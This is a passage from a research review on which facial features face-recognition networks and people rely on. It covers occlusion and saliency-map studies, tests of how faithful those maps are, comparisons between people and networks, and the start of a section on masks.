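| Mouth | (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Forehead | (4, 3) | 1.00 | −0.04 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the system would fail to match the photographs if something covered her eyes. The drop for the forehead is negative, so covering it made the photographs more alike. That could happen if she had a fringe in only one of them.

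Knoche and Rigoll (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, used this idea to map whole faces. They moved a small square across a photograph five pixels at a time, recorded how the similarity changed, and combined the changes at each point. This produced a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an image affected a model's output. As a check, they copied the eye region from one photograph in a pair onto the other. The map marked the copied region as similar and the rest of the face as different.

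Any damage to a photograph may lower the score, so a drop has to be compared with a baseline. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares the drop from blurring the face with the drop from blurring an equal area of background around the face.

A second method uses gradients. A network is a long chain of simple calculations, and a computer can work backwards through them to find how much a tiny change at each point of the photograph would alter the similarity. This is fast, but the effect of a tiny change may not accurately predict the effect of covering the whole nose.

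The third method is to build a network that processes small patches separately, so that researchers can see what each patch contributes. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*. Their network produces a map as part of comparing two faces, while Knoche and Rigoll's method, by their count, has to run a network 2,260 times to make one map.

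### Maps that favour the nose

In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) used gradients to study nine existing networks. They compared photographs of the same person, using 10 to 20 photographs for each of 1,000 people. They then traced the similarity back to the networks' early layers, where the maps are detailed enough to separate an eye from a cheek. Separate software labelled the regions of each photograph.

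Nearly the whole face contributed something to a match. The table shows each region's share of this contributing area and of the most important 1 per cent of pixels. The ranges cover the nine networks.

| Region | Share of all contributing area | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Both eyebrows | 2.5–3.8% | 3.6–5.2% |
| Both eyes | 1.1–2.6% | 1.4–4.5% |
| Mouth | 2.8–4.1% | 2.4–4.7% |
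| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
| Other facial skin | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |

The nose has by far the largest share of any named feature, but it is also much bigger than an eye. Dividing the second column by the first for each network roughly corrects for size. The nose appears among the top pixels 1.7 to 3.6 times as often as expected from its area, and the eyes 1.2 to 2.4 times. The eyes have the higher ratio in four of the nine networks. The figures are therefore good evidence that networks use the nose heavily, but weaker evidence that they use it more than the eyes per unit of area.

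About half of the most important area was skin with no label of its own, such as the cheeks and forehead. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this category is too general to show which details matter. The result still suggests that networks combine information from across the face rather than depending on a few separate features.

They also found that the maps were more alike for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. To measure this, they scaled each map so that its values added up to 1, and calculated the overlap between two maps P and Q:

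overlap = Σ √(P × Q)

The sum runs over every point in the image. Identical maps score 1, and maps with nothing in common score 0. Across layers of six of the networks, average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.57 for maps of the same person and from 0.04 to 0.13 for maps of different people.

Networks may therefore rely on different features for different people, as human observers did with Frank Sinatra and David Steel, but the overlap scores probably exaggerate the differences. Borsukiewicz and colleagues aligned each person's photographs with one another but don't mention doing so for photographs of different people. Two maps that both highlighted the nose would overlap poorly if the noses were in different places. The maps also varied a great deal between photographs of the same person. For one person, the nose's share of the top pixels ranged from 4 to 44 per cent.

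### Networks that see one patch at a time

Ozturk and colleagues divided photographs into overlapping squares and trained a separate network for each position, except that mirror-image positions on the left and right shared one. They then tested how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. The table shows the results for three squares, each half the width and height of the photograph. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

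| Visible part | Average over seven sets of photographs | Set with large differences in facial hair |
|---|---|---|
| Top middle | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Centre | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Bottom middle | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| Whole photograph | 95.1% | 93.7% |

A network that saw only the centre of each photograph, a quarter of its area, recognised people almost as well as one that saw the whole photograph. The lower part of the face was usually more useful than the upper part, but the upper part was more useful when people's beards and moustaches differed between photographs. With those photographs, the network that saw only the centre did slightly better than the one that saw everything, presumably because it saw less of the misleading facial hair.

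Each of these networks had learned to use its own patch as well as it could. Their results, like those of an ideal observer, show how much information a part of the face contains, which may differ from how much a network uses when it is given the whole face.

Ozturk and colleagues' second design comes closer to answering that question. A single network turns every patch into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the embedding. The similarity between two photographs is then a sum of contributions from pairs of patches, so researchers don't have to estimate the contributions afterwards. The nose and eyes were usually the most influential regions. Despite this restriction on its design, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

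A map drawn on one photograph still shows only part of what such a network does. Across two photographs of the same person, only 20 to 50 per cent of patches in one were most similar to the patch in the same position in the other. The figure was lowest when the head had turned, which moves every feature to a new position.

Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *VOIDFace*, also tested separate patches, in a system they designed to protect privacy. The system takes six patches from a front-view photograph of a face: each eye, each eyebrow, the nose and the mouth. It makes them the same size, passes each through its own small network, and combines the results into one embedding.

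When Muhammed and colleagues left five of the patches blank, the nose alone gave the best results in every set of photographs. Removing the nose also worsened the results most. Removing the mouth or an eyebrow made little difference, and removing one eye usually made none. They attribute the nose's success to its shape, which changes less than that of other features.

The test was more likely to understate the importance of the eyes than of the nose, because the two eyes look much alike and one can substitute for the other when it is missing. The eyes could be essential as a pair even if neither is essential alone, just as either the eyebrows or the chin was enough to tell the two brothers apart. This can't fully explain the result, because the mouth has no such substitute and removing it also did little harm.

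### Covering both eyes, or the eyebrows

The eyes tend to rank as the most important feature when a test covers both at once. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, placed a rectangle over the eyes, the nose or the mouth and compared each covered photograph with the original. Covering the eyes reduced the similarity most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. They added a margin around the eyes only, so part of the difference may come from hiding more of the face.

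Older results are consistent with this. In *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021), covering the eyes lowered accuracy considerably, while covering the mouth did not lower it much. *What makes you, you?* (Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues, 2022) swapped features between faces instead of covering them, which avoids leaving an unnatural blank, and also found that the eye and eyebrow region was the most important.

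In 2024, researchers in China tested the eyebrows separately. They trained a network to identify 512 people from about 36,000 photographs, then tested it on new photographs of the same people with one feature blanked out. Blanking the eyebrows impaired recognition the most, followed by the eyes, the mouth and the nose, even though the strip over the eyebrows was half as large as the patches over the other features. The eyebrows also ranked first in tests of other network designs. Sadr and colleagues had found that eyebrows similarly matter more than eyes when people recognize faces.

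However, when the researchers blurred the features instead of blanking them, the eyebrows became the least important of the four, even with the strongest blur. The network apparently relied on eyebrows being in the right place, but not on their detail. A blurred eyebrow is still a dark smudge above the eye. Blanking it removes the smudge and adds a hard-edged shape that no real face has, so the blanking experiment can't separate the effect of losing the eyebrows from the effect of adding that shape.

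### Why do the results disagree?

| Test | Most important feature |
|---|---|
| Gradients in nine networks (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | Nose, or sometimes the eyes after a correction for size |
| Network that compares patches (Ozturk and colleagues) | Nose and eyes |
| One of six patches shown alone, or removed (Muhammed and colleagues) | Nose |
| Rectangle over both eyes, the nose or the mouth (Santos and colleagues) | Eyes |
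| Feature blanked out (the 2024 experiment) | Eyebrows |
| Feature blurred (the 2024 experiment) | Eyes |

The nose ranks as the most useful part when researchers treat each eye as a separate part or add up area, but the eye region ranks first when they remove both eyes or both eyebrows together. These results are compatible because the nose may be the most useful single part of a face, while the eyes and eyebrows together are more useful than the nose.

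The shape of the covered area matters as well as its size. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) points out that a rectangle centred on one feature may partly cover several others. For instance, a box over both eyes is likely to cover the bridge of the nose too. Changing one patch may also change how a network processes the rest of the face, just as a mask can change how a person sees someone's eyes.

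The choice of fill for the covered pixels can also change the result. Knoche and Rigoll tried black, white, grey and speckled squares on the same photographs and got the weakest map with black. They also found that small squares picked out details that large ones missed. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, explain that a black square adds sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. Blurring avoids the edges but may leave enough information for a modern network to use.

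The nose may seem more important than it is because it is usually near the middle of the picture. Before a network processes a photograph, software usually rotates, scales and crops it so that the features fall in standard places. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) found that methods which cover parts of the image tend to produce maps of important areas that are too concentrated on the centre. Cropping can also affect which kind of network does best. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) compared networks for the eye region with networks for whole faces and found that the results were sensitive to cropping.

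The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Two of the networks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested had the same design but had learned from different collections of photographs. The nose made up 29.7 per cent of the most important area in one and 26.2 per cent in the other, compared with 19 to 21 per cent in the seven networks with other designs. The nose's share therefore differed less between these two networks than between them and the other seven, but networks with different designs had often learned from different photographs as well.

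The network in the eyebrow experiment was trained on a dataset that is small by current standards, and it only had to tell 512 known people apart. It may have relied on features that happened to separate those people, as the ideal observer in Montreal relied on the sides of ten faces. A network that has to match people outside its training data needs features that work for them too.

### How faithful are saliency maps?

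A saliency map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect the network's output. A map centred on the eyes and nose can look sensible to a person even if the network didn't use those regions.

Researchers often check a saliency map with deletion and insertion tests, which *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) adapted to pairs of faces. A deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures the network's accuracy after each step. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a plain image and adds the most important pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed or added, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

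Suppose a network's accuracy starts at 100 per cent and falls to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when no pixels are left. If removing the half of the pixels that one map ranks highest lowers accuracy to 60 per cent, that map's deletion score is 67.5. If removing another map's top half lowers accuracy only to 90 per cent, that map's score is 82.5. The first map is better because its score is lower.

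Zhang and Günther used both tests to compare five methods on three networks. Their own method, FAME, traces gradients all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, stops at a coarse grid near the end of the network and stretches the grid to fit the photograph. CorrRISE covers random patches and calculates how strongly each one is associated with the similarity score. These are the results for the deepest network, on photographs of people wearing sunglasses:

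| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Grad-CAM, point by point | 60.4 | 90.1 |
| Feature-guided gradients | 58.1 | 83.7 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 | 91.2 |
| FAME | 56.1 | 92.1 |

FAME did best here and in most of the other comparisons, but often by a small margin. With photographs from a distant surveillance camera, three of the other four methods had better deletion scores than FAME.

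The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same map. With the deepest network and faces seen from the front, CorrRISE had the best insertion score of the five methods (96.8) and the worst deletion score (86.5). The pixels its maps highlighted were enough for a match, but the network could still match the face without them by using the rest of it.

FAME highlighted different regions depending on the photographs. The maps usually centred on the nose and mouth, even when people wore sunglasses. When a scarf covered someone's mouth, the maps highlighted the eyes and forehead. When one photograph was a profile, they highlighted the bridge of the nose and the outline of the cheek, which are visible from both angles. An average over thousands of photographs hides these changes, so a single ranking of features may not describe a particular comparison well.

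Zhang and Günther also found a serious problem with Grad-CAM. The method stretches a grid over the photograph, which makes sense only if each square depends on the part of the face beneath it. That was roughly true of a shallow network, but in deeper ones, squares at the top of the grid depended on information from the centre of the face. Grad-CAM maps of deep networks can therefore highlight the wrong place.

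This casts doubt on one finding from the eyebrow experiment. The researchers used Grad-CAM on a network with about a hundred layers. Grad-CAM gave the eyebrows less weight than any other feature, even though blanking them hurt recognition the most. The researchers suggested, speculatively by their own account, that the network fails to shift its weight to other features when the eyebrows are blanked. The map may also have placed the eyebrows' influence elsewhere on the face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using early layers.

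Ozturk and colleagues ran their own deletion and insertion tests, measuring similarity instead of accuracy, and included randomly generated maps. On one standard set of photographs, the random maps scored 0.66 on both tests. A gradient method from *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) also scored 0.66 for insertion but did better than the random maps for deletion (0.48). Knoche and Rigoll's method did better on both tests (0.79 for insertion and 0.28 for deletion), and the patch network did best (0.82 and 0.20).

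The gradient method's developers had tested it differently, by placing patches in photographs to cause errors and checking whether the maps showed where the patches were. This test is useful because researchers know the right answer. But a method that can locate an obvious foreign patch may still be poor at showing how a network uses an ordinary nose.

Deletion and insertion scores depend on some of the same choices as the maps they are meant to check. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists among these choices the replacement for the removed pixels, the size of the pieces and the output measured. If a method builds its map by covering patches in black, and the test also blacks out pixels, the map may score well partly because it reflects the network's reaction to black patches.

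### Which findings hold across methods?

The best-supported finding is that the central features matter more than the edges of the picture. Ozturk and colleagues used squares a quarter of the photograph's width. The best one, near the centre, gave 89 per cent accuracy on average, while those in the corners gave about 60 per cent. In the eyebrow experiment, patches over the eyes lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points and patches over the mouth by 21, compared with 6 for patches in random places. In all nine networks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues studied, hair and background made up a smaller share of the pixels that contributed most than of the whole contributing area.

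Networks can also often make up for a missing feature by using others. In the eyebrow experiment, covering the eyes and mouth together lowered accuracy by 68 points, compared with a total of roughly 54 points when each was covered separately. This would happen if each feature partly made up for the loss of the other. With all four features covered, the network correctly identified fewer than 10 per cent of people, down from about 86 per cent.

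The most useful part of the face depends on what else is visible and on what has changed between the two photographs being compared. The evidence doesn't support a fixed order of importance for the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. Even the mouth, which comes last in several experiments, ranked above the nose in the eyebrow experiment. It also did better than the eyes and eyebrows in some of Muhammed and colleagues' tests, which used photographs of people at different ages.

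## Do people and networks identify faces by the same features?

Networks trained on faces respond strongly to changes in several features that people also rely on, including the lips, eyes and eyebrows. But people cope with some altered pictures far better than networks do, and at least one small network did not respond to changes in face shape that make people see a different person. How similar people and networks seem depends on the judgement being compared, the photographs the network was trained on and the faces in the test.

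Equal accuracy doesn't show that people and networks use the same features. An observer who looks only at eyebrows and one who looks only at chins will both tell the two invented brothers apart every time. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, give the example of a network that recognises horses by a watermark that happened to appear on the horse photographs in its training set. The network could get as many pictures right as a person without having learned what a horse looks like.

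Something similar may happen with identical twins. In *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), a network did at least as well as people at telling twins apart from different angles. Its scores agreed with people's judgements in some conditions and hardly at all in others, and the researchers could not explain why. People seem to tell twins apart partly by moles, freckles and scars. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) says that matching faces by such marks is radically different from what current networks do, and that researchers have tried it with much more detailed photographs.

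### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison gives people and networks the same pictures and the same task, and uses the same method to find which features each relies on. A mismatch in any of these could create a false difference between people and networks, or hide a real one. Many Bubbles maps come from people naming ten faces they had learned, while most region maps for networks come from pairs of photographs of strangers. If the two kinds of map disagree, the cause could be the faces or the method.

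The hardest part of comparing people with networks is using the same method for both. People can answer questions, but a recognition network only produces embeddings, so researchers usually compare people's ratings with the distances between embeddings.

In an eye-movement experiment by Dunn and colleagues, nine networks matched faces better from the areas ordinary viewers had looked at than from randomly placed glimpses. People therefore tend to look at parts of the face that are useful to networks, though people and networks may use those parts differently.

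### Features that make a face look like someone else

Abudarham and Yovel (2016), in *Reverse engineering the face space*, looked for "critical features", which make a face look like a different person when they are changed. They started with 20 features that people can name, such as lip thickness and how far the ears stick out. Fifty-five students each rated four of these features in photographs of 100 white men. Another 36 people judged pairs of men on, for example, which one had the thicker lips.

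Abudarham and Yovel then checked how well people agreed when judging each feature, reasoning that a feature nobody can judge consistently is of little use for telling people apart. In the first task, the typical correlation between two raters was 0.80 for lip thickness and over 0.70 for hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, but only 0.37 for the distance between the eyes and 0.34 for mouth size.

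To test whether the features people agreed on were also the critical ones, the researchers edited 15 faces, replacing about five features in each with those of other men. Forty-eight people compared each edited picture with a different photograph of the original man, so that they could not simply look for the edit. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people). The researchers turned the answers into a perceptual distance:

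perceptual distance = (C − S) / (D − S)

C is the average answer for the edited face, S is the average for two unedited photographs of the same man, and D is the average for photographs of two different men. If S is 1.5, D is 5.5 and C is 3.5, the edited face has a perceptual distance of (3.5 − 1.5)/(5.5 − 1.5), or 0.5, which is halfway between looking like the same man and looking like someone else.

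Seventy more people rated the features of the edited faces, which showed how far each edit had moved a face across all 20 features.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Total change in features | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | As different as possible | 24.1 | 1.03 |
| High agreement | From a random man | 16.3 | 0.92 |
| Low agreement | As different as possible | 20.8 | 0.47 |

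Comparing the second and third rows shows most clearly that the choice of features mattered more than the size of the change. Replacing the low-agreement features changed the faces more, according to people's ratings, but had only about half as much effect on who the man seemed to be.

A further experiment suggests why. When one man faced the camera and the other was turned partly to the side, people agreed much less about jaw width, chin shape, facial proportions and the nose, but they agreed about as much as before on most of the critical features, such as eye colour and eyebrow thickness. Critical features therefore seem to be ones that look much the same when the head turns.

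"Non-critical" is too strong a label for the other features, since replacing them moved a face almost halfway to being someone else. The critical set also includes hair colour, and copying another man's hair sometimes changed its length and the height of the forehead. Toseeb and colleagues found that changing the hair can badly impair recognition of a stranger, so hair may account for much of the critical set's effect. The set may also not apply to everyone. Abudarham and Yovel point out that hair colour varies little among Asian or African faces, so it would probably not be critical there.

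Within those limits, the same features seem to matter to many kinds of observer. The same group later reported that nobody recognised the celebrities they tested after four or five critical features had changed. Abudarham and Yovel extended the result to faces that people had learned during the experiment (*Same critical features are used for identification of familiarized and unfamiliar faces*). Abudarham, Bate and colleagues found that people with lifelong face-recognition difficulties and people with exceptional ability also rely on these features (*Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features*).

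### Do networks respond to the same changes?

In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) tested two networks of the same design on edited pictures of 25 men's faces. People had already rated these pictures. One network had learned to identify 1,000 people from 300 photographs each, and the other had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 object categories.

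To people, a man whose critical features had been changed looked as different from the original as another man did. The network trained on faces gave a similar pattern of distances, with critical changes moving a face much farther from the original than non-critical changes did. This difference was much smaller in the network trained on objects. It was absent in the raw pixels, so the critical edits had not simply altered more of the picture. The face network's pattern still differed somewhat from people's, but far less than the object network's did.

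The gap grew from the network's early layers to its late ones and correlated strongly (0.98) with how well each layer could match faces. Retraining only the last two stages of the object network on faces produced nearly the same pattern. A second network design, VGG-16, gave similar results.

Abudarham and colleagues argue only that whatever the network measures correlates with features such as the lips and eyebrows, not that it measures those features themselves. The main comparison also changed the critical features together, so the totals might look alike even if people were reacting mostly to the hair and the network mostly to the eyes.

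### How sensitivity to critical features grows

If the critical features are good clues to identity, a network should become more sensitive to them as it gets better at recognising people. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, tested this by training VGG-16 on 64 collections of photographs. Each collection included 2 to 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs of each person.

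The networks needed training pictures of many people, and varied pictures of each. Networks trained on fewer than ten people, or on fewer than five photographs per person, got no more than 75 per cent of a standard set of face pairs right, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether each network's embeddings put two views of the same man closer together than front views of two different men. A network that does this has learned, at least to some extent, to recognize a face from different angles. The table shows how much of the variation in each ability across the 64 networks was associated with sensitivity to each set of features.

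| Sensitivity to | Accuracy at matching faces | Seeing past the angle of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Critical features | 89% | 86% |
| Non-critical features | 30% | 21% |

This fits Abudarham and Yovel's idea that critical features are useful because they stay the same when the head turns. It doesn't prove that sensitivity to these features makes a network accurate, since more training could improve sensitivity and accuracy separately. But more training did not raise sensitivity to every feature, which makes the link harder to dismiss as a side effect of training.

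The result's implications for how people learn are less clear. Rosemblaum and colleagues note that babies in their first year mostly see about three people, from many angles, and meet many more only later. Their networks instead received each collection of faces as a whole, and all the faces were white.

*Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) reports that networks trained on more upright faces of one group had more trouble with upside-down faces and with faces from other groups, much as people do. Shared difficulties are weaker evidence of a shared strategy than responses to the same features, because different strategies can fail on the same faces.

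### The same speckle for both

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, came closer to using one method for people and networks. They applied reverse correlation to both, but the task was to judge whether a face was male or female. They added random patterns of light and dark to a face midway between the average male and female faces. Sixteen people judged 1,000 of these pictures each, and a network called VGG-Face judged 20,000. VGG-Face had originally learned to identify people, and the researchers had then trained it to tell men from women.

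The classification images from people and from VGG-Face correlated strongly (0.73). The researchers then tried AlexNet, an older network trained to classify objects. After the same extra training, it judged the sex of ordinary photographs correctly 89 per cent of the time, but it did so in a different way, since its classification image was almost uncorrelated with people's (−0.04). A version of VGG-16, which has the same design as VGG-Face but was trained on objects, also differed from people, so the training seems to explain the result better than the design does.

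The agreement was mostly in coarse detail. The correlation was 0.87 for patterns of 2 cycles across the picture but only 0.19 for patterns of 16. The weak agreement in fine detail matters for identity because the Glasgow students relied most on fairly fine detail to name faces. But two people judging the same faces might not agree closely in fine detail either, since mapping fine patterns reliably takes many more trials. The experiment is good evidence that training on identity can lead a network to human-like features, but it doesn't show that the network uses those features to identify anyone.

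### Skin or shape?

Opposing evidence comes from computer-generated faces, whose shape and skin researchers can change separately. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a ten-layer network on millions of pictures of 2,000 generated people. The network identified new pictures of these people almost perfectly.

The researchers then randomly altered either the three-dimensional shape of two of the faces or the colouring and texture of their skin. Altering the skin cut the network's accuracy by about 55 per cent, while altering the shape had no effect. Even when the researchers distorted the shape five times as much, producing grotesque faces, the network still identified them as the original people at least 94 per cent of the time.

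According to earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite, people take a change of face shape for a change of person and hardly notice a change of skin. But the experiment did not test people on these pictures. The network was small even for its time and should count as historical evidence. It also did not need to learn about shape if skin alone was enough to tell the 2,000 generated people apart. Skin is a less dependable clue in real photographs, which vary in make-up, tan, camera and lighting.

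### Can a network predict people's answers with the wrong features?

Daube and colleagues, from the same research group, added judgments from fourteen people. Each person saw sets of six generated faces, chose the one in each set that looked most like a particular colleague and rated the likeness from memory. They each did this for four of their own colleagues.

The researchers trained five networks of similar design on about three million generated pictures, each with a different goal:

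- to place pictures of the same person close together
- to name the person
- to name the person and also judge six other things, such as age and expression
- to redraw the picture it received
- to redraw the face as it would look from the front

The researchers used each network's embeddings to predict people's ratings of the faces. A network could predict the ratings well without relying on the same features as people, so they also measured how much each person's ratings depended on the faces' three-dimensional shape, and how much of that shape information the network's predictions shared.

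People's ratings depended on shape, and skin didn't help predict them. The two networks that had learned to redraw faces predicted the ratings best and shared the most shape information with people. The networks that had only learned to identify people did worse on both measures. Daube and colleagues suggest that a network can tell a fixed set of people apart using only a few isolated features, but must use the whole face to redraw it.

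A crude summary of the pixels, with no neural network, predicted the ratings almost as well as the best networks. It failed to predict the answers when the researchers turned the heads by 30 degrees and asked 12 new people to identify the colleagues. The network that redrew faces from the front came closest to those people's answers. The first test alone might have led researchers to conclude that people recognise colleagues by comparing pixels.

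Each participant's ratings had consistent quirks, which complicates treating "people" as one side of the comparison. Because of these quirks, the networks predicted a person's ratings better than the other participants' ratings did. But the researchers had to fit the predictions to each person separately, and their attempts to get ratings directly from the networks failed.

All of these networks were trained only on generated faces, and newer work suggests that this matters a great deal. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked. They compared these judgments with the predictions of six VGG-16 networks, each trained differently. On randomly chosen generated faces seen from the front, the six networks matched people's judgments about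 equally well.

The researchers therefore searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, a network trained to identify people from real photographs predicted people's answers better than one trained to identify generated people, even though the test faces were generated. It was the best predictor of all the networks when the faces were realistic. But when the generated faces looked in different directions, it predicted less well than a network trained to infer the shape, skin, pose and lighting of a face from a picture.

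Identity training may have done poorly in Daube and colleagues' experiment partly because the networks were trained on artificial faces. Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen faces had concealed real differences between the networks, which is a reason to distrust agreement found with such faces. In the test with front-facing faces, even the best network agreed with people less than the agreement between people would have allowed.

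### Hair, negatives and two-tone pictures

Two conference studies from 2025 directly compared people and networks on pictures with some of the usual clues missing. Malak and Wallraven (2025), in *Humans versus machines*, used 600 greyscale photographs of male footballers and asked whether each man was Korean, Chinese or Japanese. Fifty-three people saw only the internal features and were right 40 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Another 52 people, who also saw the hair and outline, were right 52 per cent of the time.

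Ten face recognition models averaged 75 per cent correct, and they did no better with hair than without it. People and models also tended to get different faces right. Malak and Wallraven conclude that people, unlike the models, need external features for this task.

The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers trained a separate program to predict ethnicity from the models' embeddings, using labelled photographs from the same collection, while people apparently had only their everyday experience. The result shows that the internal features contain useful information that people fail to use. It doesn't show that the models use this information when identifying someone, and people often identify a familiar person well without seeing the hair.

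In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) had people and two networks name ten celebrities from pictures that were blurred or reduced to pure black and white, with light and dark either normal or reversed.

| Picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97% | 97% |
| Blurred and reversed | 70% | 24% |
| Two-tone | 76% | 38% |
| Two-tone and reversed | 53% | 18% |

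The equal scores in the first row show that the networks could recognize the celebrities, which makes the other three rows more interesting. A two-tone picture keeps the rough layout of light and dark but loses nearly all the skin texture and most of the detail of the features. People can evidently recognize a face from what is left, or fill in the rest from memory.

The networks may still have used much the same features as people in ordinary photographs. They failed on kinds of picture that were probably not in their training data, while the people had years of experience with shadows, drawings and bad prints. Both networks, AlexNet and VGG19, are also old designs, from 2012 and 2014. Zhao and colleagues did not test a modern network trained on varied pictures, which might do much better.

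### Spacing and wholes

The distance between the eyes was among the least critical features for people, but it seems to matter for networks. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women. They moved the eyes closer together or further apart, moved the mouth up or down, or replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. They used two networks to compare opposite versions of each face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes.

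Changing the spacing of facial features altered the embeddings more than replacing the features did, especially when the mouth was moved. The edits had similar relative effects on the two networks (a correlation of 0.92). Spacing had a larger effect partly because changing it altered more pixels. But the difference made by spacing changes was also larger in the embeddings than in the pixels, while the difference made by new eyes or a new mouth was not.

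This apparent contrast with people may not be real. Strehle and colleagues tested no people. They adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, which does not guarantee that it was as large as a change of mouth. Abudarham and Yovel had asked a different question, about how eye distance varies between real men. They point out that people easily notice when the eyes move within one face but struggle to say which of two men has the wider-set eyes. People also still recognise stretched or squashed faces, even though the spacing is badly distorted. Testing the networks on the same stretched pictures would show whether they depend on spacing more than people do.

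People and networks match more closely in holistic processing. Akbari and Dobs (2025), in *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, confirmed the composite face effect in 29 people. They then gave the same faces to three versions of VGG-16, one trained on faces, one on objects and one untrained. For each version, they measured whether different bottom halves made two identical top halves less alike when the halves were aligned than when they were misaligned.

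Only the network trained on faces showed the effect with faces, mostly in its later layers, and turning the faces upside down disrupted the effect. Both trained networks showed an effect with patterns of lines, which people also see as wholes, whether the patterns were upright or upside down. Learning to identify people can therefore make a network combine the parts of a face somewhat as people do. But this similarity is in how the parts affect one another, so two systems could share it and still give quite different weights to the eyes or the mouth.

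### Which evidence bears on identity?

The experiments differ so much that a count of results for and against similarity would mean little.

| Comparison | Judgement | Same pictures for people? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abudarham and colleagues | Identity | Yes | Ratings and distances between embeddings |
| Song and colleagues | Male or female | Same base face and kind of noise | Classification images |
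| Xu and colleagues | Identity | No people tested | Network's accuracy |
| Daube and colleagues | Likeness to a colleague | Yes | Ratings, predictions and face shape |
| Malak and Wallraven | Ethnicity | Yes | Accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Identity | Yes | Accuracy |
| Strehle and colleagues | None | No people tested | Distances between embeddings |
| Akbari and Dobs | Whether top halves match | Yes | Answers and similarity of embeddings |

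Only the work on critical features tested identity, used the same pictures for people and networks, and compared particular features. It suggests that the two use similar features to identify white men in clear photographs. Zhao and colleagues' result is the best evidence that people and networks identify faces differently, though it shows where the networks fail more clearly than which features they use.

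Training explains some of the disagreement. In the experiments on critical features, speckle and composite faces, networks trained only on objects resembled people least. They resembled people more closely in Guo and colleagues' work, where people judged how alike two faces looked. Networks trained on generated faces can succeed by using clues that would be unreliable in real life, and these networks produced several of the least human-like results.

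Most of the network designs in these studies are old. AlexNet, the VGG networks and the small 2018 network are well behind current recognition systems. Even the 2026 comparison by Guo and colleagues used VGG-16, which let them vary the training while keeping the design fixed. Malak and Wallraven's ten models were the strongest recognition systems in these studies, but their study examined judgements of ethnicity rather than identity.

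None of these experiments tested a transformer, the kind of network behind most current vision-language models. The network's design could matter. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) partly covered pictures of objects with different colours. Most transformers resembled people in which colours impaired recognition most, while older networks showed the opposite pattern.

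## How far do masks and sunglasses impair people and recognition systems?

When people match photographs of strangers, putting a mask on one of the two faces typically lowers their accuracy by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Sunglasses tend to lower it slightly less. Recognition systems make far fewer mistakes than people do when faces are uncovered, but a mask can reduce their accuracy more than it reduces people's if the systems haven't been trained or adjusted for masks.

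### Matching faces in masks

Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance for familiar and unfamiliar faces*, digitally added surgical masks to photographs. They split 138 UK adults into three groups, which saw pairs of faces with no masks, one mask or two masks. Everyone took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which has 40 pairs of photographs of strangers, with both photographs in a pair taken on the same day. They then took a harder test with 80 pairs of photographs from the internet, half of celebrities and half of little-known models. When a pair in this test showed two different people, the two looked alike.

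The table gives average d′ scores (0 means guessing) for telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

| Faces | No masks | One mask | Two masks |
|---|---|---|---|
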